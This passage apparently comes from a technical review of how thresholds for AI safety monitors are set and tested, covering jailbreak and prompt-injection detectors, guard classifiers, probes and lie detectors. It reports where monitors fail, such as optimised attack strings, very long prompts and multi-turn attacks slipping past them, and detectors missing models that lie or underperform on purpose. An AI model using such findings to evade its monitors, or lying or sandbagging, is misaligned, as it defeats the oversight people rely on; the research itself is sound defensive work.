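*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R* + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

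If *k* of the *n* units score above the threshold, this simplifies to (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α. The case where the threshold is the (*k* + 1)-th highest score shows why. A new harmless unit then raises an alarm only if it ranks among the top *k* + 1 of all *n* + 1 units. If the units are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally probable, this happens with probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1). Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than the independence that the ranked-score rule needs.

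With 1,000 harmless units and a 1% budget, the method leaves nine units above the threshold, one fewer than the plain rule. The false-alarm rate averages just under 1%, but about 46% of samples still produce a threshold whose rate exceeds 1%. The minimum sample sizes for the four budgets in the table above are 9, 19, 99 and 999, and an operator with exactly the minimum has a more than one-in-three chance of exceeding the budget.

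An average over possible samples makes sense for a company that sets hundreds of thresholds and cares about the total number of false alarms. An operator who sets one threshold and keeps it for months draws only one sample, so the ranked-score rule is the better choice when going over budget would cause serious problems.

Conformal risk control is more flexible in that it works for any loss between 0 and 1 that never falls as the monitor becomes more sensitive, such as the share of a harmless task's steps that raise an alarm. It can also limit misses by choosing the least sensitive threshold that keeps the average miss rate within a set limit. This requires bad cases that are exchangeable with future ones, which is hard to believe when attackers change their methods.

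Schirmer and colleagues tested the method against a high-probability rule and two versions of the more complex *E-valuator* method. The high-probability rule has the same aim as Gao's but uses a general formula, the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound, instead of the Beta distribution. In one experiment, the monitors had to detect wrong solutions to competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote one set of solutions and got 90% right, while the small open model Mistral-7B wrote another and got 26% right. A separate model trained to check mathematical reasoning scored each step.

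Two other experiments concerned harmful text. One used Anthropic's Red Teaming data, in which people try over several turns to get a harmful answer from a model. These conversations were scored with Llama Guard, a general guard classifier. The other used FineHarm, a dataset of single exchanges, scored with a small classifier trained on FineHarm to spot harm token by token.

Both single-threshold rules kept false alarms within their limits in all the experiments. As expected, conformal risk control detected more wrong solutions than the stricter rule. One version of *E-valuator* exceeded its limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions, probably because its guarantee assumes exact likelihood ratios but the method has to estimate them.

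The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of rule. Detection was close to 100% on FineHarm but stayed below 80% on Red Teaming. At a false-alarm limit of 30%, replacing the checker's scores on Mistral's solutions with Mistral's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, cut detection from over 90% to about 50%.

The threshold-setting and test data came from the same datasets, so these results confirm that the formulas work when their assumptions hold but give little information about shifting traffic. The strictest limit in the study was 5%, while Cunningham and colleagues aimed for 0.1% in their classifiers.

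### Choosing the threshold on the test data

Picking the threshold on the test data improves some measures much more than others. Pramod and colleagues averaged the drop mentioned earlier, about 12 percentage points in well-timed alarms, over 500 random splits of the harmless transcripts. In each split, they used the plain rule with a 10% budget to set a held-out threshold on a tenth of the transcripts, then tested it on the rest.

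The drop ranged from 1 to 23 points across individual monitors, while the detection rate on the same decomposition attacks hardly changed. The held-out threshold also changed which monitor looked better. The share of well-timed alarms fell from 43% to 26% for a monitor that judged the agent's current action in light of the whole conversation, but stayed at 33% for a simpler one that saw only the current message.

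The detection rate held up because lowering the threshold can only increase it. The best threshold for detection is always the lowest one within the false-alarm budget, so searching the test data gains little. Timing, however, can improve or worsen as the threshold moves. A stricter threshold may suppress a premature alarm so that the first alarm falls inside the harm window, and a search over the test data will find the thresholds where this happens most. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the held-out procedure aimed only for 10% false alarms and ignored timing. A developer could use separate data to choose a threshold for good timing, if that data included attacks.

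Published software sometimes contains the same mistake. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) audited nine detectors that look for signs of break-ins in a computer's processes, files and network connections. Four used test labels to select a model or a threshold. The paper for one of these, MAGIC, describes setting the threshold from the false-alarm rate on harmless data, but the released code sets it from the test results.

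In a related experiment, Moon and colleagues stopped using test labels to choose which saved version of a trained detector to evaluate. A score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of attack campaigns found fell by 0.16 to 0.33, but the ranking of the four detector configurations stayed the same. A correct ranking therefore doesn't show that the published error rates are correct.

### Using the highest validation score

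Some of these intrusion detectors raise an alarm whenever a score exceeds the highest score in a period of harmless validation data. This is the ranked-score rule with *r* fixed at 1, whatever the sample size. With *N* harmless validation scores, the expected false-alarm rate is 1/(*N* + 1), so it depends on the amount of data rather than on a chosen target.

Moon and colleagues demonstrated this on CADETS, a dataset from the US defence research agency DARPA. They kept only part of the validation day's data for one trained detector. The median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464, although the detector and its scores on the test data did not change. The result comes from a single detector, so the size of the increase is only an illustration.

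With a million harmless tasks a day, a monitor with this rule would raise about 9,900 false alarms a day if the operator had collected 100 harmless validation tasks, and about 100 if the operator had collected 10,000. But the monitor would also catch less misuse with the larger sample. In condition A, the detection rate falls from 75% at a false-alarm rate of 1% to about 24% at 0.01%. Under the ranked-score rule, *r* grows with the sample, so extra data improves detection within the same budget.

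False alarms add up over longer periods, as they do over longer tasks, so Moon and colleagues warn that a threshold set with data from a short period may not suit a longer one.

### Tied scores

Language models that act as monitors often give whole-number scores from 1 to 10, so many cases have the same score. The false-alarm rate then depends heavily on whether the monitor raises an alarm only for scores above the threshold or also for scores equal to it. In the example with scores from 1 to 5, the threshold is 3, the eleventh-highest of the 1,000 harmless scores. Ten harmless cases score above 3, which gives the intended false-alarm rate of 1%, but 50 score 3 or more, which gives 5%.

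The Beta bound remains valid with ties if the monitor raises an alarm only for scores above the threshold, but the bound becomes more cautious than necessary. In the same example, the ranked-score rule selects the fifth-highest score, which is 4. Only two harmless cases score above 4, so the false-alarm rate on the sample is 0.2%. The detection rate is 40%. Gao found that his records had used "at or above" and corrected them after the test. The correction changed no results because no test score equalled a threshold.

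Tied scores can also leave an operator without a suitable threshold. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the decomposition transcripts for Pramod and colleagues, flagging scores of 9 and 10 gave false-alarm rates of about 14%, above the 10% false-alarm budget. Flagging only scores of 10 gave no false alarms, but the detection rate was 55%.

If many harmless cases get the top score, even the strictest threshold causes more false alarms than the budget allows. A monitor that judged the whole conversation gave 63% of the harmless injection transcripts the top score of 10, so any threshold that let it raise alarms would produce a false-alarm rate of at least 63%. At a budget of 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type tested on Gemma 4 had no usable threshold.

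Finer scores reduce the problem. For the open models, Pramod and colleagues asked for each score five times and used the average, which allows steps of 0.2 but takes five times as many model calls. For guard classifiers, they used the model's probability for the word "unsafe". An operator could also flag a random share of the tied cases. With Haiku, flagging every case that scored 10 and a random 70% of those that scored 9 would give a false-alarm rate of about 10%. But this can treat identical cases differently, and an attacker who scores 9 can try again.

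Even with averaged scores, the plain rule gave a mean false-alarm rate of 10.8% to 10.9% over the 500 random splits, slightly above the 10% budget. Pramod and colleagues attribute the excess to ties, although the small samples used to set the threshold could explain part of it.

### When the monitor answers yes or no

When a monitor returns only a verdict, the wording of its instructions acts as the threshold, and changing that wording can have a very large effect. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to judge 10,054 prompts, some containing instructions that an attacker had hidden in material such as emails or tool results.

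| Instructions to the monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short request for a verdict | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Request that names this kind of attack | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Request with three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Request to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The model seems to miss nearly all of these attacks with the first version and find almost all of them with the last, so testing only one version would be misleading. The "security analyst" version flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset, so an email assistant could not use it. New wording can also improve the trade-off between detection and false alarms. Naming the attack doubled the detection rate and reduced false alarms, which no change of threshold could have done.

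*AutoMonitor-Bench*, the comparison of 22 yes-or-no monitors introduced earlier, shows that the effect of wording is hard to predict. Across the 22 models, those with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates (correlation −0.54). Yang and colleagues tested four of the models with a direct request, a request to quote evidence of any misbehaviour, and a request with labelled examples. Each cell in the table gives the miss rate, then the false-alarm rate.

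| Model | Direct request | Quoted evidence | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% and 32% | 25% and 50% | 18% and 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% and 41% | 13% and 53% | 22% and 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% and 36% | 7% and 58% | 11% and 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% and 39% | 20% and 36% | 30% and 29% |

The prompt asking for evidence included an instruction to be conservative and report nothing if the evidence was insufficient. Three of the four models still raised many more false alarms with this prompt, perhaps because a model that looks for something to quote usually finds it. Yang and colleagues conclude that prompting mainly moves the operating point. That fits these three models, but Qwen3-14B both missed less and raised slightly fewer false alarms when asked for evidence.

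All these false-alarm rates are far too high for a deployed monitor. They would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because many of the harmless cases in the benchmark are answers to requests designed to make a model misbehave.

Further training can also shift the operating point. Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on examples of sycophancy, where a model gives a wrong answer because the user suggested it. The trained model's miss rate fell to between 1% and 21% across the six parts of the benchmark, which on its own would have made the training look successful, but its false-alarm rate rose to between 64% and 93%.

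An operator should therefore choose the wording as carefully as a threshold, using harmless cases kept separate from the test. For a single version fixed in advance, 59 harmless units without a false alarm are enough for 95% confidence that its false alarm rate is at most 5%. With four versions to choose from, at least one is more likely to pass by luck, so each has to meet a stricter standard. Dividing the permitted 5% risk of error equally among them raises the minimum to 86 such units for each version.

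## Testing the fixed threshold in conditions it was not set on

The rules for setting a threshold from data limit false alarms only while the traffic stays the same. To find out how a threshold might behave on other traffic, developers can treat some of their existing data as if it were new.

### How to run the test

The developer divides the data into conditions, such as datasets, user groups, prompt lengths or kinds of attack. They set one condition aside, choose the threshold on the rest by a rule written down in advance, and apply that threshold unchanged to the condition they set aside. Then they put that condition back and repeat the test with the next one.

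The test is more demanding when the developer leaves the condition out of more of the development process. Leaving it out of only the threshold-setting data tests whether the threshold transfers. If the training data also lacks the condition, the test covers the monitor's weights too. A realistic test also leaves the condition out of every comparison used to choose between designs, because an attack invented after launch would be missing from all three.

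The results should give the false-alarm rate and the detection rate for each condition, since an average can hide a failure in one of them. They should also give the number of cases behind each rate, because if there are ten small groups, the worst one will look bad partly by chance.

### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, ran such a test on detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They used four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) and four detectors that examine a model's internal computation:

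- A linear probe, trained on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts.
- GradSafe, which works out how training on a prompt would change the model's weights, and compares the result with that for known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect, which looks for signs of refusal in the activations.
- MTK, which compares a prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious. At each layer of the model, it counts how many malicious reference prompts are closer to the new prompt than the nearest harmless ones are. A prompt gets a high score if these counts change from layer to layer in an unusual way.

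A fifth detector, windowed perplexity, only measures how improbable each stretch of the text is.

The team set each threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. It then measured false alarms on 500 harmless ToxicChat prompts, which come from real users. For comparison, it also set the thresholds on about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts. The table shows detection averaged over twelve families of attack.

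| Monitored model | MTK false alarms, Dolly threshold | Probe false alarms, Dolly threshold | Probe detection, Dolly threshold | Probe detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

With 200 threshold-setting prompts, some error is normal, but chance would rarely produce an actual false-alarm rate above about 9%. Tehabsim and colleagues also set MTK's threshold on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly one, and MTK still raised fewer false alarms than with the Dolly threshold, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number. On real users' prompts from WildChat, the Dolly thresholds exceeded the budget in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, whose false-alarm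 rate fell to 1.6%. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not exactly.

Part of the problem may be specific to the setup. Other Dolly prompts were among the harmless examples used to train the probe and build MTK's reference set, so both methods probably scored new Dolly prompts as unusually harmless.

Resetting the thresholds on ToxicChat brought MTK's false-alarm rate down to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but much of its earlier detection had depended on the looser thresholds that caused the excess false alarms. The twelve attack families include translation into Zulu, splitting a request into innocent parts, persuasive rewriting, and SAA, which wraps the request in a template and adds an optimised string of characters. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA but detected only 0.2% of these attacks. On Llama-2, it had an AUROC of 0.902 for Zulu translation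 but detected only 3.4%. On Mistral, it detected every SAA prompt but only 10.8% of attacks from AutoDAN, a method that evolves jailbreak templates, despite an AUROC of 0.925 for AutoDAN.

The original SAA prompts all contained the same request, so the team built 850 new ones with different requests. MTK detected 11.2% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. When the team removed the added string, detection rose to 93.5% and 96.9%, so the string had prevented MTK from detecting most of the requests.

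At a stricter budget of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. Windowed perplexity did worse on most families and had a mean AUROC of only 0.574 on Llama-2. But on three of the four models, it caught every SAA prompt at this budget, while the other detectors caught at most 0.2%. A team that chose detectors by mean AUROC would have discarded the only detector that worked against SAA.

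### Changing the reference data

MTK's scores depend on its reference prompts, so a developer can change which attacks it catches without redesigning the detector. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts structured like SAA attacks, then reset the threshold for 5% false alarms. As a control, they replaced the same number with ordinary malicious prompts. The figures are averages over three versions of the reference set.

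| Monitored model | SAA detection: original, control, SAA-shaped | Detection of the other eleven families: original, control, SAA-shaped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4%, 0%, 71% | 61%, 56%, 56% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2%, 0.2%, 100% | 79%, 79%, 73% |
| Mistral | 44%, 36%, 32% | 47%, 42%, 10% |
| Vicuna | 1%, 1%, 100% | 56%, 56%, 49% |

The new reference prompts closed the gap on Llama-3 and Vicuna but worsened detection of other attacks. On Mistral, they worsened almost every result. MTK detects prompts that differ from harmless ones in any direction, so adding examples of an attack doesn't necessarily raise that attack's scores. With the test prompts unchanged, SAA detection on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which reference prompts were randomly drawn. The random seeds in MTK's published settings gave higher mean AUROCs than nearly all of the 50 runs tried for each model, so results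 from those settings alone would overstate MTK's typical performance.

The study used published attacks that were not designed to evade these detectors, and adaptive attackers would probably do better. Some families were small, with as few as 19 prompts. The WildChat labels came from an automatic process, and some detectors were adaptations of the original software. Detecting a prompt also does not necessarily prevent harm. In a manual check, only 3 of 40 answers that an automatic judge had labelled harmful contained harmful content that somebody could act on.

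### Leaving out whole datasets

Fomin also withheld conditions from training. The study trained probes to recognise malicious prompts using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Under ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the pooled data and tests on the rest, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time and tested the probe on that dataset, the pooled AUROC was 0.912. Across four language models, the drop in AUROC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

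Many of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe that recognises a dataset's style can get the label right without recognising an attack. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the same activations 89.1% of the time, so the style is easy to recognise. For example, at a threshold of 0.5, the probe flagged 0.8% of harmless emails from the company Enron when its training data included other Enron emails, but 17.4% when it included none.

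At the same threshold, detection ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, to 98.9% on InjecAgent, where attackers plant instructions in tool results. A probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks, so a developer who changes the monitored model has to repeat the test.

The best threshold varied from 0.01 to 0.73 between datasets, but this range exaggerates the shift in scores. Fomin chose the best threshold by F1, which depends on the share of malicious prompts. In BIPIA, one of the datasets with a best threshold of 0.01, 95% of prompts are malicious. Flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.98, so a very low threshold is bound to score well. For the dataset with a best threshold of 0.73, using 0.5 instead lowered F1 by less than one point. Deepset offers better evidence of a misplaced threshold, because only 37% of its prompts are malicious,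 yet F1 was eight points lower at 0.5 than at 0.01.

Fomin tried seven repairs, and none came close to closing the gap:

| Repair | Change in accuracy on held-out datasets, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Train the probe against an opponent that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give small datasets more weight (two versions) | −1.0 and −0.5 |
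| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Remove 22 features tied to particular datasets (on Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

Removing the 16 directions raised detection by 21 points on one dataset of malicious emails and lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, so deleting the dataset information also damages attack detection. Fomin tuned these repairs only moderately, so better-tuned versions might work better.

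### Short prompts and very long ones

In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds on short prompts and tested them on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, in which the request came before, after or among large amounts of code. The linear probe that averages over tokens failed on long prompts, and so did some more elaborate designs. Some of those designs flagged too many prompts and others too few.

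| Monitor | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, attacks over several turns | Missed, attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% | 20.9% | 38.5% |
| Rolling attention probe | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Rolling attention probe, scored by MultiMax | 1.9% | 8.1% | 1.7% | 22.0% | 23.0% |
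| AlphaEvolve probe | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 27.6% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

All seven had false-alarm rates of about 1% or less on ordinary short prompts, so those rates gave no indication of what would happen on long ones.

An attention probe scores each token and averages the scores using learned weights. Even small weights on hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens add up and dilute the score of a malicious request. A MultiMax probe avoids this dilution by taking the highest token score for each of several learned patterns, called heads, and adding these up. But a longer prompt offers more chances for a harmless token to score high. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a prompt of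 1,000 tokens would raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time.

The rolling probe averages over each group of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. This probably helps because a single odd token has less influence, while a real request usually spans several tokens. The probe needed no long prompts in training. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but required 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

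AlphaEvolve, Google's automated search for better programs, found another probe design that kept working on long prompts. But the search had used some long prompts to compare candidates, so they were not a new condition for this probe. The team also had to exclude about four fifths of the long attacks because they were built from requests in the training data, and this limited the number left for testing.

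The designs that solved the length problem still missed 22% to 32% of attacks spread over several turns and 23% to 43% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, so success in one held-out condition did not carry over to the others.

### Unfamiliar kinds of lie

For lie detectors, the scores themselves often fail to transfer. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), working with Anthropic, induced open models to lie in twelve settings, such as contradicting a fact they had stated correctly before, agreeing with a user's mistake, or pretending to be bad at chess. They then trained Gemma-3 models on half of the kinds of lie to answer whether they had lied, and tested them on the other half.

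AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. If scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.95 would mean a detection rate of 50% at 1% false alarms, and an AUROC of 0.75 would mean about 9%. Hopkins and colleagues published no error rates at a fixed threshold, and a threshold set on the kinds of lie used in training could have done even worse on the others.

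Detectors transferred to new kinds of lie that superficially resembled the ones they were trained on. Training on false claims of being unable to draw with text characters helped detectors catch deliberately bad chess, since both involve a pretended inability. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught deliberate underperformance, and adding more kinds of lie to the training data didn't help. The lies were detectable, since a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple instructions and no training.

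*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found a similar limit for probes on ten deception datasets. The best single probe had a mean AUROC of 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the mean to 0.797. Even knowing exactly which kind of deception to expect would have left these probes far from useful at a low false-alarm rate.

### Finding the cause of a failure

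When a monitor does badly in a new condition, the developer should check the labels and the software first. About a quarter of the labels in the study by Hopkins and colleagues changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with more information. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to say false things, and found little evidence that most of them believed their statements were false. A lie detector that does not flag such a model may be correct. The paper also found a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold for an earlier deception probe. Correcting it reduced the probe's detection rate at 1% false alarms from at least 96% to 73.2%.

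The next step is to calculate the AUROC from harmless and bad cases within the new condition. If it is low, the score has failed there, and moving the threshold will not fix the monitor. HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.090 for SAA on Llama-3, so the attack scored lower than the harmless prompt in about 91% of pairs. Developers cannot calculate the AUROC from datasets with only one class, like many of Fomin's, unless they take the other class from elsewhere.

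A probe's AUROC may be low on new data simply because the activations have shifted or changed scale. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) checks for this by scoring the new data twice. It first standardises each feature with the mean and spread of the training data, which are all a deployed auditor would have, and then with those of the new data. If the second scoring ranks the cases much better, the probe may need new scaling rather than new weights. The second scoring is only a diagnostic because it uses the whole new dataset at once.

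If the AUROC is high but the error rates at the fixed threshold are wrong, the developer should reset the threshold on harmless cases from the new condition, keeping the same budget, and measure both error rates on further cases. If the monitor then works, the old threshold was in the wrong place. If it meets the budget but still detects little, too many harmless cases score above the bad ones in the part of the range the operator can use.

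MTK's result for SAA on Llama-2 is an example of this second problem. If attack and benign scores were normally distributed with equal spread, its AUROC of 0.942 would mean a detection rate of about 72% at 5% false alarms, but the actual rate was 11.4%. On the ROC curve, detection jumped to 100% as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, so nearly all the attack scores lay just below the threshold. An operator could fix this by accepting slightly more false alarms, but would need a better monitor if the curve were flat around the false-alarm budget.

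### How much of the error comes from the threshold

The calibration loss measures how much a misplaced threshold adds to the cost. It is the actual cost minus the minimum cost that any threshold could achieve on the test data. Few papers report enough results to calculate it in each condition, though *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) comes close.

Schwarz trained probes on five language models to separate openly harmful requests from ordinary instructions, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of the harmful ones. On new data of the same broad kind, the AUROCs were at least 0.996. The probes wrongly flagged at most 1.2% of the requests in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Schwarz then tested the probes on 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic. For example, one person might ask how to deploy malware,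 and another how to analyse it during an authorised investigation.

The table shows misses and false alarms at the original threshold, each out of 70. Each cost is the miss rate plus the false-alarm rate (β = 1), so a monitor that never raises an alarm has a cost of 1. To calculate the reset cost, Schwarz chose thresholds on four fifths of the pairs and tested them on the rest.

| Monitored model | AUROC on the pairs | Misses and false alarms | Actual cost | Cost after resetting | Difference |
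|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.701 | 0 and 69 | 0.986 | 0.657 | 0.329 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.751 | 1 and 69 | 1.000 | 0.657 | 0.343 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.812 | 4 and 57 | 0.871 | 0.457 | 0.414 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.818 | 0 and 68 | 0.971 | 0.571 | 0.400 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.860 | 4 and 48 | 0.743 | 0.457 | 0.286 |

Resetting the threshold removes between a third and a half of the performance loss, and the rest comes mainly from the scores. The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, but some harmless requests on dangerous topics scored higher than harmful ones on milder topics, so no single threshold can separate all the harmful requests from the harmless ones.

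The difference probably slightly underestimates the calibration loss, because the reset thresholds came from other pairs, whereas the minimum cost uses the best threshold for the test cases. The split also applies only when β is 1, which treats the two error rates as equally important. At a β of 99, the first row's actual cost would be about 98, and never raising an alarm would still cost 1. Nearly all of the 98 would count as calibration loss, but only because switching the monitor off would avoid it. The table doesn't include the ROC points needed to tell whether another threshold would be useful.

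The kind of probe also affected whether the threshold erred towards false alarms or missed detections. Schwarz trained three other kinds on the same data and set their thresholds by the same rule. These probes raised false alarms on at most 21% of the legitimate requests but detected only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Language models wrote the pairs of requests and Schwarz reviewed them, so real users' requests may overlap more or less than these do.

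For the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues give neither the AUROC nor the best threshold within each condition, so the split can't be completed. But their results for an earlier set of error weights provide a second operating point. One MultiMax probe had false alarms on 44.0% of long harmless prompts and missed no long attacks. Under the earlier weights, which led to a stricter threshold, the same design had false alarms on 3.8% of the harmless prompts and missed 2.2% of the attacks. At a β of 1, its weighted error on long prompts was 0.44 with the first threshold and 0.06 with the stricter one. Most of the failure seems to have come from the threshold, although the team may have selected different training runs of the probe under the two sets of weights.

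The published figures do not allow even this estimate for the attention probe. It missed 87.9% of long attacks under one set of weights and 92.2% under the other, and raised no false alarms on long prompts with either set. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks, but the figures do not show how many false alarms it would have caused.

### From known conditions to unknown ones

The number of conditions limits what can be concluded from these tests, however many prompts each condition contains. If future conditions were random draws from the same population as the tested ones, the calculation for harmless units without a false alarm would also apply to conditions. At 95% confidence, a threshold that passes in all of 5 tested conditions could still fail in up to 45% of future ones. Passing in all of 17 lowers that limit to 16%, and lowering it to 5% requires passing in all of 59. Fomin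 merged two datasets before testing, so the 105,000 prompts make up 17 conditions.

Developers test on the datasets that exist, which are not a random sample of real conditions. Some are so similar that leaving one out hardly makes it new to the monitor. Fomin checked this by leaving out every dataset in a category at once. For direct harmful requests, accuracy fell from 71.1% with one dataset left out to 44.6% with both left out, because each had prepared the probe for the other. For jailbreaks and hidden instructions, the extra drop was one point or less. Developers should therefore hold out the broadest group that could plausibly be new after deployment, such as all agent traffic rather than one agent benchmark.

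Test conditions also become less informative as a team reuses them. To compare language models, Fomin selected the layer of each model that did best overall on the held-out datasets. No layer was best everywhere, and a team that keeps choosing designs this way gradually fits them to conditions that were meant to be unseen. One or two conditions should stay unused until the design is final.

A threshold set with a safety margin can tolerate moderate changes in conditions. *CARE* (2026) tests a system that checks medical summaries for omissions, with thresholds meant to keep an error measure at or below 15%. When the researchers applied thresholds set on one dataset to another, the error stayed within the limit in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the other. The original thresholds were cautious, which left room for the error to rise. They were also inefficient on the new data, and *CARE*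 recommends choosing new thresholds for each setting.

A margin of that size would not have kept the MTK thresholds within their budget, which they exceeded up to fivefold, and a margin against false alarms makes misses more likely. Attackers also look for conditions in which the monitor fails. A detector of unfamiliar inputs may catch some of their attempts, but an attack can also make a harmful request look more ordinary to the monitor, as the SAA attacks did. For such attackers, the lowest detection rate in any tested condition is a better guide than the average, though the true rate may be even lower.

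## Making one threshold hold across conditions

An operator whose threshold fails in a new condition can either move the threshold or change the scores so that the old threshold works again. Most methods for changing the scores come from speaker recognition, where a new microphone, language or room can shift every score. Some closely resemble methods used in work on language models.

### Resetting the threshold

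The easiest remedy is to collect harmless cases from the new condition and use them to reset the threshold by the same rule. As Tehabsim and colleagues explain, a threshold is tied to the harmless traffic used to set it, so false alarms may exceed the budget when that traffic changes. If the reset raises the threshold, the monitor will usually detect less misuse.

It is hard to guess which changes require resetting the threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) studies models that answer a question only when they seem certain enough. The threshold for answering was meant to keep the risk, a measure of wrong answers, at or below 0.10. The risk was 0.078 when the prompt became more formal, and resetting the threshold changed nothing. But when the prompt asked for explicit reasoning steps, the risk at the old threshold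 was 0.203.

A reset also needs data from the new condition. At a false-alarm budget of 1%, the ranked-score rule needs at least 299 harmless units. A new customer whose agents run 20 harmless tasks a day would take 15 days to supply them, and the monitor would have to use the old threshold until then. Ferrer, McLaren and Brümmer (2021) write in *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* that a speaker-recognition threshold from one dataset is unlikely to suit another, even when the conditions seem very similar.

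### Calibrating scores with one scale and one shift

The standard way to turn raw scores into log-likelihood ratios is to multiply them by a scale and add a shift:

ℓ = *a* × *s* + *b*,

where *s* is the raw score and ℓ the calibrated one. Logistic regression finds *a* and *b* from labelled cases by minimising

−π × (mean of log *q* over bad cases) − (1 − π) × (mean of log(1 − *q*) over harmless cases).

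Here π is an assumed prior and *q* is the probability that a case is bad, given its calibrated score and that prior. A confident mistake adds a large penalty. When π is ½, the formula equals Cllr apart from a constant factor.

For any single β, applying the threshold log β to the calibrated scores flags the same cases as applying a suitably moved threshold to the raw scores, because calibration with a positive scale keeps the scores in the same order.

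In condition A of the running example, the correct formula is ℓ = 3*s* − 4.5. In condition B, where every score is one point higher, it is ℓ = 3*s* − 7.5. An operator who uses A's formula on traffic from B gets log-likelihood ratios that are 3 too high, which overstates the evidence about twentyfold. Any single shift is wrong for at least one condition, because the scores in A and B have not moved by the same amount.

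Developers of guard models often use a simpler version called temperature scaling, which changes the scale but not the shift. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), it reduced the average gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy from 4.3% to 1.5%. A second guard, which reasoned before giving its verdict, assigned 99.8% of cases a probability of almost exactly zero or one. Rescaling or shifting scores cannot restore distinctions they have lost. With the false-alarm rate limited to 1%, this guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

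Calibration is harder to preserve when the data change. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests models that estimate whether a guardrail's verdict is correct. On datasets left out of training, the models ranked verdicts well, but even the best-calibrated model had an average gap of about 20 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy.

In *WeDefense*, Zhang, Rohdin and colleagues (2026) measured how much logistic regression helps detectors of computer-generated speech. They fitted its scale and shift on the development data of ASVspoof5, a public collection of real and fake recordings, and applied them to the evaluation data.

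| Detector and data | Cllr before and after | Actual cost before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SSL-MHFA, development | 0.403 and 0.076 | 0.121 and 0.047 |
| SSL-MHFA, evaluation | 1.279 and 0.564 | 0.417 and 0.224 |
| ResNet18, development | 4.143 and 0.538 | 0.741 and 0.283 |
| ResNet18, evaluation | 5.919 and 0.914 | 0.887 and 0.723 |

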